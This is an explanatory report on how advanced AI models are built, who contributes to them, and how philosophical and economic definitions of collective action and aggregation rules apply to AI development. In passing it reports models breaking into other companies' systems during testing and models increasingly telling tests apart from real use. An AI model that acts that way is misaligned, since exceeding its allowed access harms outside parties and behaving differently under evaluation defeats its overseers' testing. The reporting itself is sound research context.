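# Collective action in AI development: what it is and why building advanced AI takes coordinated human effort

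## How an advanced AI model is made and who takes part

Advanced AI models are computer programs that write text and software, answer expert-level questions, produce images and carry out tasks on a computer. To make one, a company or research institute sets up a very large network of adjustable numbers and trains it. During training, computers run data through the network and change the numbers a little at a time until the output gets better. No programmer writes out the rules for these tasks. Many people contribute to a model, and most of them never meet. Some work for the company that trains it, some make its chips, and others wrote web pages years ago that ended up in its training data.

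In the broad sense, collective action means several agents' actions combining to produce a result. In AI development, it raises the questions of whether one person or company could build one of the most capable models alone and whether they could make such models safe alone. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, links collective action to safety and social benefit because outcomes will depend on what many different people do. That reasoning concerns how AI turns out, not how many people it takes to build a powerful model.

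### Developers and the frontier

A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the word more broadly, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts a model or system. A firm that builds a customer-service chatbot around another company's model is a developer under this broader definition but a customer under the narrower one.

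A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability, meaning what it can do, is at or near the highest reached at the time. The label soon becomes outdated. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September, according to the company's *The demand for frontier intelligence*. GPT-6.2 followed in November.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all frontier developers. In November they released new top models: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon from Google on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI on the 17th. Those dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a small technical site's roundup based on the companies' own announcements. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a tally on a Hindi-language news site, puts Meta in the same group and counts 44 major models from the four companies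 in 2026 up to mid-November.

Which model is ahead depends on the test. TecAdmin reports that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on the AutomationBench benchmark, slightly behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but kept mostly using an older Anthropic model, because Astra had become less useful in many ways even as it got more intelligent. "Highest general capability" is therefore a rough ranking, and several models can share the top spot.

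### The steps from chips to release

Frontier developers disclose little about how they work, which Bengio and colleagues list as a main gap in the evidence. The whole sequence is easier to see in Olmo 3, a smaller family of language models built by a team led from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. The largest version has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Olmo 3 is well below the frontier, but the order of the steps is much the same as for a larger model.

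A developer first needs compute, a term for both the computing work of training and running a model and the chips that do it. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics. Google developed an alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU), specifically for machine learning. The chips sit in data centres, which are large collections of networked servers that use a great deal of electricity. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the main training run of a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Olmo 3 used 1,024 chips. Some developers run their own data centres and others rent time from specialised compute providers, so at this step a developer depends on a chip maker, a power supplier and sometimes a compute provider.

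Developers and data workers next collect text, images and other material, most of it from the internet, and clean it. They remove duplicates and harmful content, filter for copyright and privacy problems, and may remove passages with dangerous technical knowledge. The Olmo team assembled a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and drew a mixture of about 6 trillion from it. One source was a large stock of academic PDFs, which the team converted to plain text with a tool it had built for the purpose. This step requires a huge amount of other people's writing, as well as labour to sort it.

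In pretraining, the step that takes the most time and computing power, the developer feeds this material through the network. The network's only task at this stage is to predict the next token, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its parameters. Over trillions of tokens, the network comes to represent grammar, facts, styles and a good deal of reasoning. The result is called a base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining took about nine and a half days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes. Two shorter phases followed, one using 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question-answering, and the other using long documents so that the model could handle long inputs.

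The Olmo team divided and coordinated the work of choosing the material for that mathematics-and-coding phase. Members tested individual data sources separately in quick experiments that used little computing power. Central tests then compared whole mixtures, because a source that helps by itself may help less when combined with others.

A developer can also choose to delay pretraining. Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, to leave more time for safeguards, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

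A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions until it has gone through post-training. In this step, the developer trains the model further on worked examples of good answers and may then use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from people who compare or rate answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a proof is correct. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as highly labour-intensive and only moderately demanding of compute, though synthetic data, which algorithms generate, is reducing the labour. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, with several attempts at each stage under different settings.

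That brings the total for Olmo 3 to roughly 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this figure mostly covers applying a recipe they had already settled on, and leaves out research that might have lengthened the schedule.

A developer can also use a shortcut called distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation is cheap and works well, but someone must already have built the teacher. It therefore spreads existing capabilities to more developers and cannot directly produce capabilities beyond those of the best existing models.

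Developers alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets its specification. Some tests measure how well the model performs on mathematics, coding or science questions. In red-teaming, people deliberately search for inputs that lead to harmful behaviour. Red-teaming needs specialists in the danger at issue, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and benefits from people with no stake in the launch. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release test scores do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

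Before release, the developer builds the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. At this stage the developer also adds filters that block dangerous requests and "scaffolding" that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. The developer then decides who gets access. It can keep the system for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. The developer continues to fix the model after release, drawing on users' complaints and ratings.

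### The people and organisations involved

Contributors to a model have very different relationships with its developer, which a head count doesn't show. Some work under the developer's direction, some sell to it, some check its work, and some have no dealings with it.

The people most closely involved are the developer's own researchers and engineers, who design the network, choose the data and keep the training run going. Researchers employed elsewhere can also be part of the team. The Olmo 3 team came from nine institutions, most of them universities. Other researchers contribute by publishing methods. Most current models use the transformer, a network design that anyone can read about and build.

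Suppliers of chips, computing services and electricity deal with developers mainly through contracts and prices, and they don't need to know what a particular model is for. These roles can overlap. Google, for example, develops TPUs and trains the Gemini models.

Two groups of people produce the data. Writers, programmers and photographers put their work online for their own reasons, and much of it went into training sets without any arrangement with a developer. Data labellers are paid to sort data, write example answers or judge which of two responses is better, often under international contracts.

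Open-source contributors write software and give it away under a licence that lets others use and change it. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), for example, is a teaching and research library from seven contributors that covers the full pretraining of small language models. It builds on PyTorch, a much larger open-source project. A student with a suitable computer could use the library to train a small model without asking anyone for help, which is about as close as anyone gets to building a language model alone. The student would still depend on those seven people, everyone who worked on PyTorch, and whoever made the chip.

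Outside evaluators test a developer's models and examine its safety practices. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assess its models and practices, Global News reports. OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluator, as thezvi noted. These evaluators need the developer's consent to see most of what they examine.

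Besides making laws, governments can intervene directly in a model's release. When OpenAI finished GPT-5.6, the US government asked it to limit the early preview to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, compare this with an earlier directive that had Anthropic restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about what they could do in cyberattacks. In both cases, the government influenced who could use a model that the developer had already trained.

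Users come last in the sequence. They supply feedback, and their spending helps pay for the next model. OpenAI found that its business customers' weekly requests to its frontier models, per active user, grew 3.5 times between late April and late November 2026, while requests to all its models grew 1.4 times. These are the company's own figures and cover only its customers. The growth came from thousands of separate decisions that nobody had to organise, and together they make it worthwhile to train a larger model.

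### Why capability and safety are separate questions

Safety means avoiding serious harm from building or using an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a property of the system itself, which is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. The wider definition has the advantage of covering accidents during development, before a system has any customers. For example, models have broken into other companies' systems during testing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

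Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin, so training gave them the same abilities. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Products with the same abilities can differ in safety because the chance of harm depends heavily on which requests each product refuses and who may use it.

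Capability and safety can also advance at different speeds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the improvement of capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. This would make no sense if each gain in capability brought a matching gain in safety. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see the company, though a call to slow down is an unlikely way to promote a firm that sells new models.

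The people whose choices matter also change. Amodei (2026) wrote in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risks depend heavily on the people who build AI and on the societies that govern it. A developer can test what its new model can do, but whether the model does harm depends partly on its safeguards, what users do with it, and what governments allow.

One company can set a new frontier with a single model, but making "such models" safe means making every model at that level safe. In December 2026, at least three companies are training them.

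## What counts as collective action

Social scientists, philosophers and writers on AI define collective action differently, and whether the people who contribute to an AI model take part in it depends on the definition. The choice of definition matters because showing that a model had many contributors is much easier than showing that those people had to agree on anything.

### Three definitions

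The broadest definition comes from a 2021 paper in *Technology in Society* by de Neufville and Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They define collective action as separate agents doing things that "in some way combine to achieve a result". The words "in some way" leave open how the actions combine, so the agents need not know each other or want the same thing. "Produce" would be a better verb than "achieve" if the definition is to cover accidents, since people usually achieve what they were aiming at.

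De Neufville and Baum apply this definition both to making AI systems more capable and to making their effects safer and more beneficial. Their paper introduces social scientists' ideas about collective action and reviews earlier writing that applied them to AI. They found a sizable but scattered literature with little grounding in the wider social science. Much of it concerned races, in which companies or armed forces compete to develop AI quickly. Researchers have remained interested in the subject since then. *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 journal article, takes a collective action perspective on governing AI worldwide.

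Baum and de Neufville have not always described the idea in the same way. When Baum announced the paper in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's newsletter, he wrote of people working together to achieve outcomes that no individual could achieve alone. De Neufville, then the institute's director of communications, wrote a summary that drew on public choice theory, the economic study of political decisions. He explained that collective action is necessary where outcomes depend on people with different interests. The definition in the paper's abstract does not require that the outcome be beyond one person's reach or that people's interests differ. Under that definition, two colleagues who want exactly the same thing can still take part in collective action.

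Baum's wording is close to an older definition by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage forests, fisheries and water. In *Understanding Collective Action*, Ostrom (2004) wrote that collective action occurs when "more than one individual is required to contribute to an effort" to achieve an outcome. Her examples include villagers who harvest food together, maintain an irrigation system or patrol a forest to make sure others follow the rules. Unlike the broad definition, hers requires that people contribute to an effort and that a single contributor not be enough.

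A strict reading of the first condition would exclude some of Ostrom's own examples. A farmer could harvest a small field alone, given enough days. She may need her neighbours only if the crop has to be in before the rain. Whether an outcome requires several people therefore depends on how one describes it, including how soon it must happen.

Economists often start with a group whose members share an interest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that a shared interest often isn't enough to make people act, since each can hope that others will contribute instead. Ostrom calls this a collective action problem and distinguishes it from collective action itself. Villagers who repair their canal every spring without a quarrel are acting collectively, even if they solved the problem long ago. A shared interest is also a poor test of who contributes to a result. People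 can share an interest and do nothing about it, and a writer whose web page ends up in a training set may share no interest with the company that uses it.

Philosophers usually have a more demanding idea in mind, that of people acting *together*, as two friends do when they paint a house. Many of them call this collective action, but "joint action" is clearer. *Shared Agency*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate, asks what remains of the things we did together after we subtract what each of us did. The usual answer is that the participants had suitably related intentions. John Searle, Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert each give a different account of what those intentions are.

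In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) argues that intentions of the form "we intend to do this" are basic, meaning that they cannot be built out of intentions of the form "I intend to do this". On his view, each participant has such a "we-intention" in their own head, and can have one even when they wrongly believe that someone else is taking part. For example, a man might think he is helping a stranger push a stalled car when she is only stretching her calves before a run. His intention is collective in Searle's sense, but the two are not pushing a car together.

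Bratman thinks ordinary intentions are enough if they have the right content and connections. Each painter must intend that *the two of them* paint the house and that their more detailed plans fit together. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it all purple, they do not share an intention to paint it. They must also be disposed to adjust their plans if they conflict, so a lucky fit is not enough.

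Gilbert's central notion is joint commitment, which begins when everyone has openly expressed readiness to take part and ends only when everyone agrees to end it. In her well-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together. If Jack walks so fast that Sue cannot keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him, which shows that he owed her something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers accept that the participants have some kind of commitment to each other but find it too strong to say that nobody may leave without the others' consent.

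### Where the definitions part

Searle, quoted in Ludwig's *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (2007), compares two scenes in a park. In the first, people are sitting on the grass in different places when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. In the second, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet, because the choreography calls for them to converge on the shelter. Searle holds that only the dancers act collectively. Since the movements are identical, he concludes that the difference lies in the people's intentions.

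Whether the runners act collectively under the broad definition depends on which result is considered. If the result is that each person stays dry, their actions don't combine, because each runner's action keeps only that runner dry. If the result is a crowded shelter, their actions do combine, and the runners have taken part in collective action without meaning to. Even then, they don't meet Ostrom's definition, because although crowding the shelter takes more than one person, nobody contributes to an effort to crowd it. The dancers meet all three definitions, provided the piece needs more than one dancer.

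The definitions differ more over pollution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which many people pursue their own projects and cause severe environmental damage as a side effect. No individual has enough influence to intend damage on that scale, and the polluters are too loosely connected to intend it as a group. Their actions combine to produce the damage, so this is collective action in the broad sense. Most philosophers of joint action would exclude it, although some have offered it as a possible example of people doing something jointly without intending to.

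In climate ethics, *Whose Fault Is It?* (2023) discusses "unstructured collective harms", which arise from the actions of many agents who neither coordinate nor intend to cause harm. A related article, *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, traces some accounts of climate responsibility to a rough intuition that both causing and averting these harms take joint or collective action. Treating causing and averting alike hides an important difference, because a very large number of people can warm the planet without coordinating but would be very unlikely to stop warming it without doing so.

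Ludwig describes an opposite case, in which a man is already pushing a car when someone joins him. He accepts the help, and from then on they intentionally push the car together. This is joint action, and also collective action in the broad sense, but on a strict reading of Ostrom it is neither, because one person was enough to move the car. Unlike the polluters, who are all (or nearly all) necessary but intend nothing together, these two intend to push the car together even though one of them is unnecessary. Evidence that a result takes many people is therefore not evidence that they must intend to act together, and evidence that people intend to act together is not evidence that the result takes many people.

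Ludwig also distinguishes doing something together from doing it together *intentionally*. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps on different days, or that there was one singing and each of us, and nobody else, was an agent of it. Neither reading requires a group mind, and the second requires little connection between the people. In one extreme example, inmates of three separate institutions each dream that an angel has given them a part in blowing up the Golden Gate Bridge, with partners they must never meet. They escape and, by coincidence, set off their explosives at the same time. They have blown up the bridge together, but Ludwig thinks they did not do so together intentionally.

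In later work, Ludwig, a philosopher who has spent years studying joint intention, argues that all collective action consists of individual agents contributing to some event or state. This is nearly de Neufville and Baum's definition. The broad sense used by economists and political scientists therefore has a philosophical defense too.

### Cooperation without shared intentions

Even people who work closely together may not share an intention. Salomone-Sehr's *Cooperation* gives the example of a big firm with many layers of management and a fine division of labour. A worker on the assembly line may not care about the firm's profits or know what his part is for, but he can still cooperate with his boss and the people next to him by doing his job.

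Salomone-Sehr describes an old-fashioned firm whose director makes every decision alone. Only the director intends to carry out the plan, yet everyone in the firm can still be cooperating. Salomone-Sehr uses this example to answer the objection that the firm itself has an intention, even if the workers do not all share it.

Salomone-Sehr proposes two conditions instead. People's activities must interlock in the service of a common purpose, and nobody may undermine anyone else's agency, for example by coercion or exploitation. Two boxers in a clinch fail the first condition because each adjusts his moves to the other's only to frustrate him. Two strangers picking up bottles on the same beach may also fail it, because they have the same aim but neither's work depends on the other's. Prisoners of war whose captors force them to build a bridge fail the second condition, even if the prisoners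 and captors share the intention to build it.

When people have competing interests, cooperating means accepting a burden or giving up an advantage for a result that benefits others too. A well-paid assembly-line worker cooperates in Salomone-Sehr's everyday sense without giving up anything.

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, applies the argument to dancers, an example that was meant to show the importance of shared intentions. Suppose every dancer is a narcissist who would gladly perform alone if the others failed to turn up, and each follows the steps that an authoritarian choreographer has assigned. They share no intention to perform the piece, but they are still performing it together. On this account, people act together when their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps explain why they conform. A central planner can assign the parts, but there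 may be no planner if something like natural selection keeps the patterns of activity that work and eliminates the others.

The argument is convincing about firms. It would be strange to deny that employees who dislike one another and work only for the wages built their product together. The account is less convincing in marginal cases. Salomone-Sehr accepts that commuters who steer around each other in a crowded subway station are cooperating, because they avoid collisions and so share the space. Searle's runners in the rain also avoid collisions, so it seems that they too must be cooperating, at least in not knocking each other over, although Searle used them as an example of people acting separately.

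### Five cases from AI development

The table applies the three definitions to five kinds of contribution. The last column covers coordination, which means fitting separate actions to one another and does not require shared intentions.

| Case | De Neufville and Baum: do actions combine to produce a result? | Ostrom: does the outcome require more than one contributor to an effort? | Searle, Bratman and Gilbert: do the participants intend to act together? | What fits the actions to one another? |
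|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on a software library who never meet | Yes | Yes for a large library, perhaps not for a small one | Regular contributors may; one-off contributors may not | Shared rules and agreement about the code |
| People whose web pages train a model without their knowledge | Yes | It takes many writers, but they join no common effort | No | Nothing when they write; the developer selects and combines the pages later |
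| A chip maker and a developer with a contract | Yes | Yes, unless the developer can make the chips itself | For the sale, but not necessarily for the model | Contract and price |
| Rival developers who together speed up the field | Yes | The speed may depend on several rivals, but they join no common effort | No | Usually only their reactions to each other |
| One firm, as a single agent | No | No | No | Does not arise |
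| The same firm, as thousands of staff | Yes | Yes, if the work is too much for one person | Philosophers disagree | Command and assigned roles |

The volunteers' work can be collective action even if they have never met. Two programmers who know each other only through comments on code can each intend that they build the library together and can adjust their plans when they clash, which is the core of what Bratman requires. The case is different for a user who fixes one bug because it annoyed her and then leaves. It would be odd for anyone to rebuke her for leaving. Salomone-Sehr uses a similar case against Gilbert, in which a woman practises her teaching skills on a friend at a climbing wall and the friend can politely go home without asking her permission. A capable programmer might also have written a small library such as *OpenLanguageModel* alone. That would count against calling the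 work collective action only under Ostrom's definition, since the seven people who did contribute still combined their work.

People who put up web pages years ago contributed to a model later trained on those pages, but they did not intentionally make it together with the developer. The closest comparison is an example of Searle's that Ludwig examines, in which Jones stirs a hollandaise sauce while Smith pours in the ingredients. If they are cooking together, each does so as part of their making the sauce. But if Jones just notices Smith pouring and takes the opportunity to stir, both contribute to the sauce without intentionally making it together. The people who wrote the web pages are like Smith in this second case, and the developer is like Jones. Salomone-Sehr's looser account does not include the writers either, because no plan for a model explains why they wrote what they did.

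This could change even if the pages stayed the same. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that journalists, researchers and creative professionals need to be able to bargain collectively with companies that build AI products, to get reasonable terms and a sustainable return on what they contribute. If they succeeded, developers would get later writing through an agreement, much as they get chips. The writers would also be acting together when they bargained, even if they did not want to help build a model.

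The contract between a chip maker and a developer looks much like one of Gilbert's joint commitments. Both sides openly agree, and each can complain if the other drops out. But they have committed themselves to exchanging chips for money, and the chip maker need not care whether the model turns out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel example of a graduate student during the space race. The United States increases funding for physics in order to beat the Soviet Union, and the student takes the money and does research on rockets. His work serves the government's purpose, but he is thinking about his career and mortgage and does not care about beating the Soviet Union.

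Rivals are the hardest of the five to think of as acting collectively. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of de Neufville and Baum's paper, AI races might hasten the arrival of beneficial AI. If they do, the developers' actions combine to produce a faster pace, even though each developer would have preferred the others to go slower. This would not become joint action even if all the developers believed that competition was good for humanity. Searle imagines a graduating class at a business school who have learned from Adam Smith that pursuing self-interest benefits everyone. Each graduate sets out to get rich and thereby do his part for humanity. Searle denies that they are acting together, even though they share a belief and have the same kind of goal.

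Rivals can still act jointly toward a narrower goal. Two chess players try to beat each other, but they may also share the intention to play by the rules. In Searle's view, as Salomone-Sehr reconstructs it, their game can be cooperative under one description and not under another. Developers could likewise agree on a safety test and still compete for customers.

Whether a single firm's work counts as collective action depends on the level of analysis. In the sentence "OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra", the company is one agent, so the release is not collective action under any of the definitions. At the level of the employees who did the work, the same release involved a great deal of collective action. Either level is legitimate, but an argument that switches between them partway through is flawed. For example, it may be true that one company could build advanced AI alone, but that doesn't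 support the claim that one person could.

Some philosophers think that treating a group as one agent can be more than a convenience. Philip Pettit's argument uses the example of three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from a Chicago airport. They agree to take it only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each colleague thinks the train fails exactly one of these tests, and each picks a different one, so all three conclude that they should not take it. But on each test, two of the three think the train passes. If the group reasons from these majority views, it takes the train, even though none of its members would have chosen to.

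Pettit takes this as a sign that some groups have minds of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out a more ordinary explanation, in which each member wants the group to be consistent and follows a procedure that keeps it so. Ludwig rejects group minds altogether. A company's release committee could easily end up in the colleagues' position over three safety tests, and it would help to know that its decision may not match any member's own view. But it's possible to work out who contributes to an AI model without settling whether groups have minds, as long as it's clear whether the contributors being counted are firms or people.

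### Whether the broad definition says too little

One objection to the broad definition is that almost all production combines the actions of two or more people. A loaf of bread from a shop takes a farmer, a miller, a baker, a driver and someone to make the oven. If that is all collective action means, then the claim that "AI requires collective action" is obvious, and true only in the sense that bread requires it too.

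Salomone-Sehr illustrates the objection with an example about coffee. When many people drink a lot of coffee, their combined consumption can strain the water supply where it is grown. We don't need a special notion of shared agency to explain this, because each person acted for his or her own reasons and the effects added up. An account of acting together should distinguish such cases from people doing something together, which the broad definition of collective action does not try to do.

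This criticism of the bare claim is right. Moving to Ostrom's definition hardly helps. In that broad sense, the claim that AI *requires* collective action means that one agent is not enough to build it, which is also true of nearly everything in a shop. Moving to joint action gives the claim real content but makes it far too strong, because the people who wrote the web pages contributed to the model without intending to make one with anyone.

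A worse danger than triviality is that a writer proves the weak claim and then relies on the strong one. In his summary of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's paper, de Neufville first explains that safe and beneficial AI needs collective action, meaning that the actions of many separate parties will affect the outcome. A few lines later, he writes that it will require many different people "working together". Hardly anyone could deny the first claim, but the second needs an argument, because polluters' combined actions also determine an outcome and polluters are not working together. A short summary for general readers is bound to be a bit loose, but other people could easily build a bad argument by treating the two claims as the same.

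To be informative, the claim should identify the contributors that the result depends on. A baker needs a miller, but usually any of several will do. Learning that only one mill in the world could grind the flour would be much more interesting. The claim should also explain how the contributions combine. More bakers make more bread, but one bad ingredient can spoil a loaf however good the others are. Finally, the claim should specify whether the contributors' interests agree. The farmer and the baker both gain from a sale, so they need little persuading, but polluters may each gain from polluting and all be worse off as a result.

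According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, de Neufville and Baum separate cases where individual and collective interests converge, such as setting up common platforms for AI, from cases where they diverge, as in adversarial competition. They also ask whether a result depends on one actor or a combination of actors, and distinguish between types of goods, for example by whether anyone can keep other people from using them. How a case is classified depends on the particular situation, not on the definition, and could turn out differently for chips, training data and safety tests.

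De Neufville thinks AI needs collective action for three purposes: to agree on rules and standards, to develop AI that is broadly beneficial and not merely profitable for its developers, and to avoid competition or conflict that makes AI unsafe. These claims are substantial because each could be false. For example, the most profitable AI might also be the most beneficial, in which case developers could produce it by pursuing their own interests.

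### Why the broad definition is still the useful one

A broad definition of collective action suits a study of what AI development requires because it assumes little in advance. Whether one person or company could do the work alone is a question of fact, and under Ostrom's definition, one would have to answer it before calling anything collective action. Under the broad definition, two people pushing a car are acting collectively even if one of them could have moved it alone. Whether the contributors had to intend anything together is also a question of fact, and a definition that requires shared intentions would exclude the web writers and the rival developers from the start.

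The drawback is that "collective action" suggests people who have organised themselves, and many writers on AI use it in roughly that way. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) applies the term to AI workers, some of whom Reis regards as geopolitical actors. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is about collective governance, in which communities look after the data, models and computing power they produce and depend on. Both involve much more organisation than a crowd of polluters has.

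From here on, this report uses *collective action* in its broad sense, which includes results that nobody intended together. *Joint action* is collective action in which the participants intend to act together. *Coordination* means fitting separate actions to one another by command, contract, price, shared rule or agreement. Salomone-Sehr's indifferent assembly-line workers take part in coordinated collective action but not in joint action. Most people who contribute to an AI model under a contract are probably in a similar position.

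## How separate contributions combine into one result

Two groups can put in the same work and get very different results because their contributions combine differently. An aggregation rule describes how individual contributions determine the common result. Whose extra effort would help depends on this rule, and sometimes only one member can improve the result.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

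Economists who studied public goods used to assume that contributions simply add up. (A public good is a benefit, such as clean air, that nobody can easily withhold from others and that one person's use does not reduce.) In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out two alternatives. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions and X is the result, the three rules are:

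- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest contribution

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a round island whose inhabitants build dikes along the shore. The lowest dike determines how well the whole island is protected against a flood, as Kovenock and Roberson explain. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work put into it, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest point, only that point matters. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest wall matters.

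Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, *Why cooperate?*, gives each of these rules a chapter. Anomaly's 2009 review with the same title describes the result as a spectrum. At one end, a single country could protect everyone from an asteroid by building a missile system to divert it. At the other, the world can eradicate polio only if every country does its part. Climate change falls in between, since Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a significant difference but the large emitters' cuts add up.

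### Thresholds and products

Some contributions are worth nothing until there are enough of them. Half a bridge, for example, doesn't get anyone across a river. Under a threshold rule, the result is 1 if the contributions reach some total T, and 0 otherwise. People sometimes build thresholds into agreements on purpose. Anomaly notes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, but only after a quorum had signed.

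Under a product rule, contributions multiply. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his version after the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because it launched at a temperature that made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer argues that many kinds of production are like this. A company with an excellent product and excellent accounting can still fail because of its marketing.

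Suppose five actors contribute 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 units. The table shows the result under each rule and how it changes if one actor adds one unit. The threshold is 18 units in total.

| Rule | Result now | If one of the fours becomes a 5 | If the 1 becomes a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Threshold of 18 | 0 (failure) | 1 (success) | 1 (success) |
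| Product | 256 | 320 | 512 |

Under the sum, it makes no difference who adds the unit. Under the weakest link, the four larger contributors cannot raise the result by themselves, and 12 of the 17 units are already wasted, because five contributions of 1 would have given the same result. The fifth actor can raise the result only to 4, because the other four contributions then limit it too. Even if the fifth actor contributed 10, the result would stay at 4. Under the best shot, the fifth actor would have to go from 1 to 5 to make any difference.

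Under the threshold rule, one extra unit from anyone turns failure into success, but only because the group is exactly one unit short. If the threshold were 20, one more unit would not be enough, and if it were 17, the group would already have succeeded. Under the product rule, an extra unit from anyone improves the result, but one from the weakest actor doubles it, while one from any other actor raises it by a quarter.

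*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tests the weakest-link rule on AI systems. In one game, ten AI agents each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each receives twice the *smallest* effort in the group, minus its own effort. If all ten choose 10, each gets 10 points. If nine choose 10 and one chooses 0, the nine each lose 10 points and the one gets nothing. Even so, the rule discourages free riding (benefiting without contributing) more than the other rules do, according to the theory and experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

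Many real cases fall between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his earlier paper, gives a formula for cases between the sum and the weakest link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 would give the five contributions a result of 4.75. An extra unit from the weakest actor would then add a whole unit to the result, while one from a stronger actor would add only a sixteenth. Stronger actors can still help a little, which is probably closer to how most shared dangers work than a strict minimum is.

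The effect of adding contributors also depends on how their contributions combine. A newcomer can't lower the sum or the maximum without doing active damage, and can't raise the minimum. Varian finds something similar when people choose how much effort to make. If effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable when efforts add up. It makes the system less reliable when the result depends on the weakest effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard to take care. If everyone is identical, adding people to a weakest-link system makes no difference.

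### When chances multiply

The product rule is the natural one for accidents, because independent chances multiply. Leaving out capital, Kremer's formula for a firm's expected output is:

E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

Here n is the number of tasks and B is the output per worker if everyone does everything perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after one worker performs one task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always reduces the value by 5%. Kremer can treat these as equal because the firms in his model care only about averages. That would be a bad assumption for severe accidents, since a 5% chance of a catastrophe is very different from a certain 5% loss in value.

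Small differences in quality grow quickly under this rule. With a hundred tasks, the product keeps about 37% of its value if each is done at 0.99, but less than 1% if each is done at 0.95. Adding people doesn't fix this in Kremer's model, which assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

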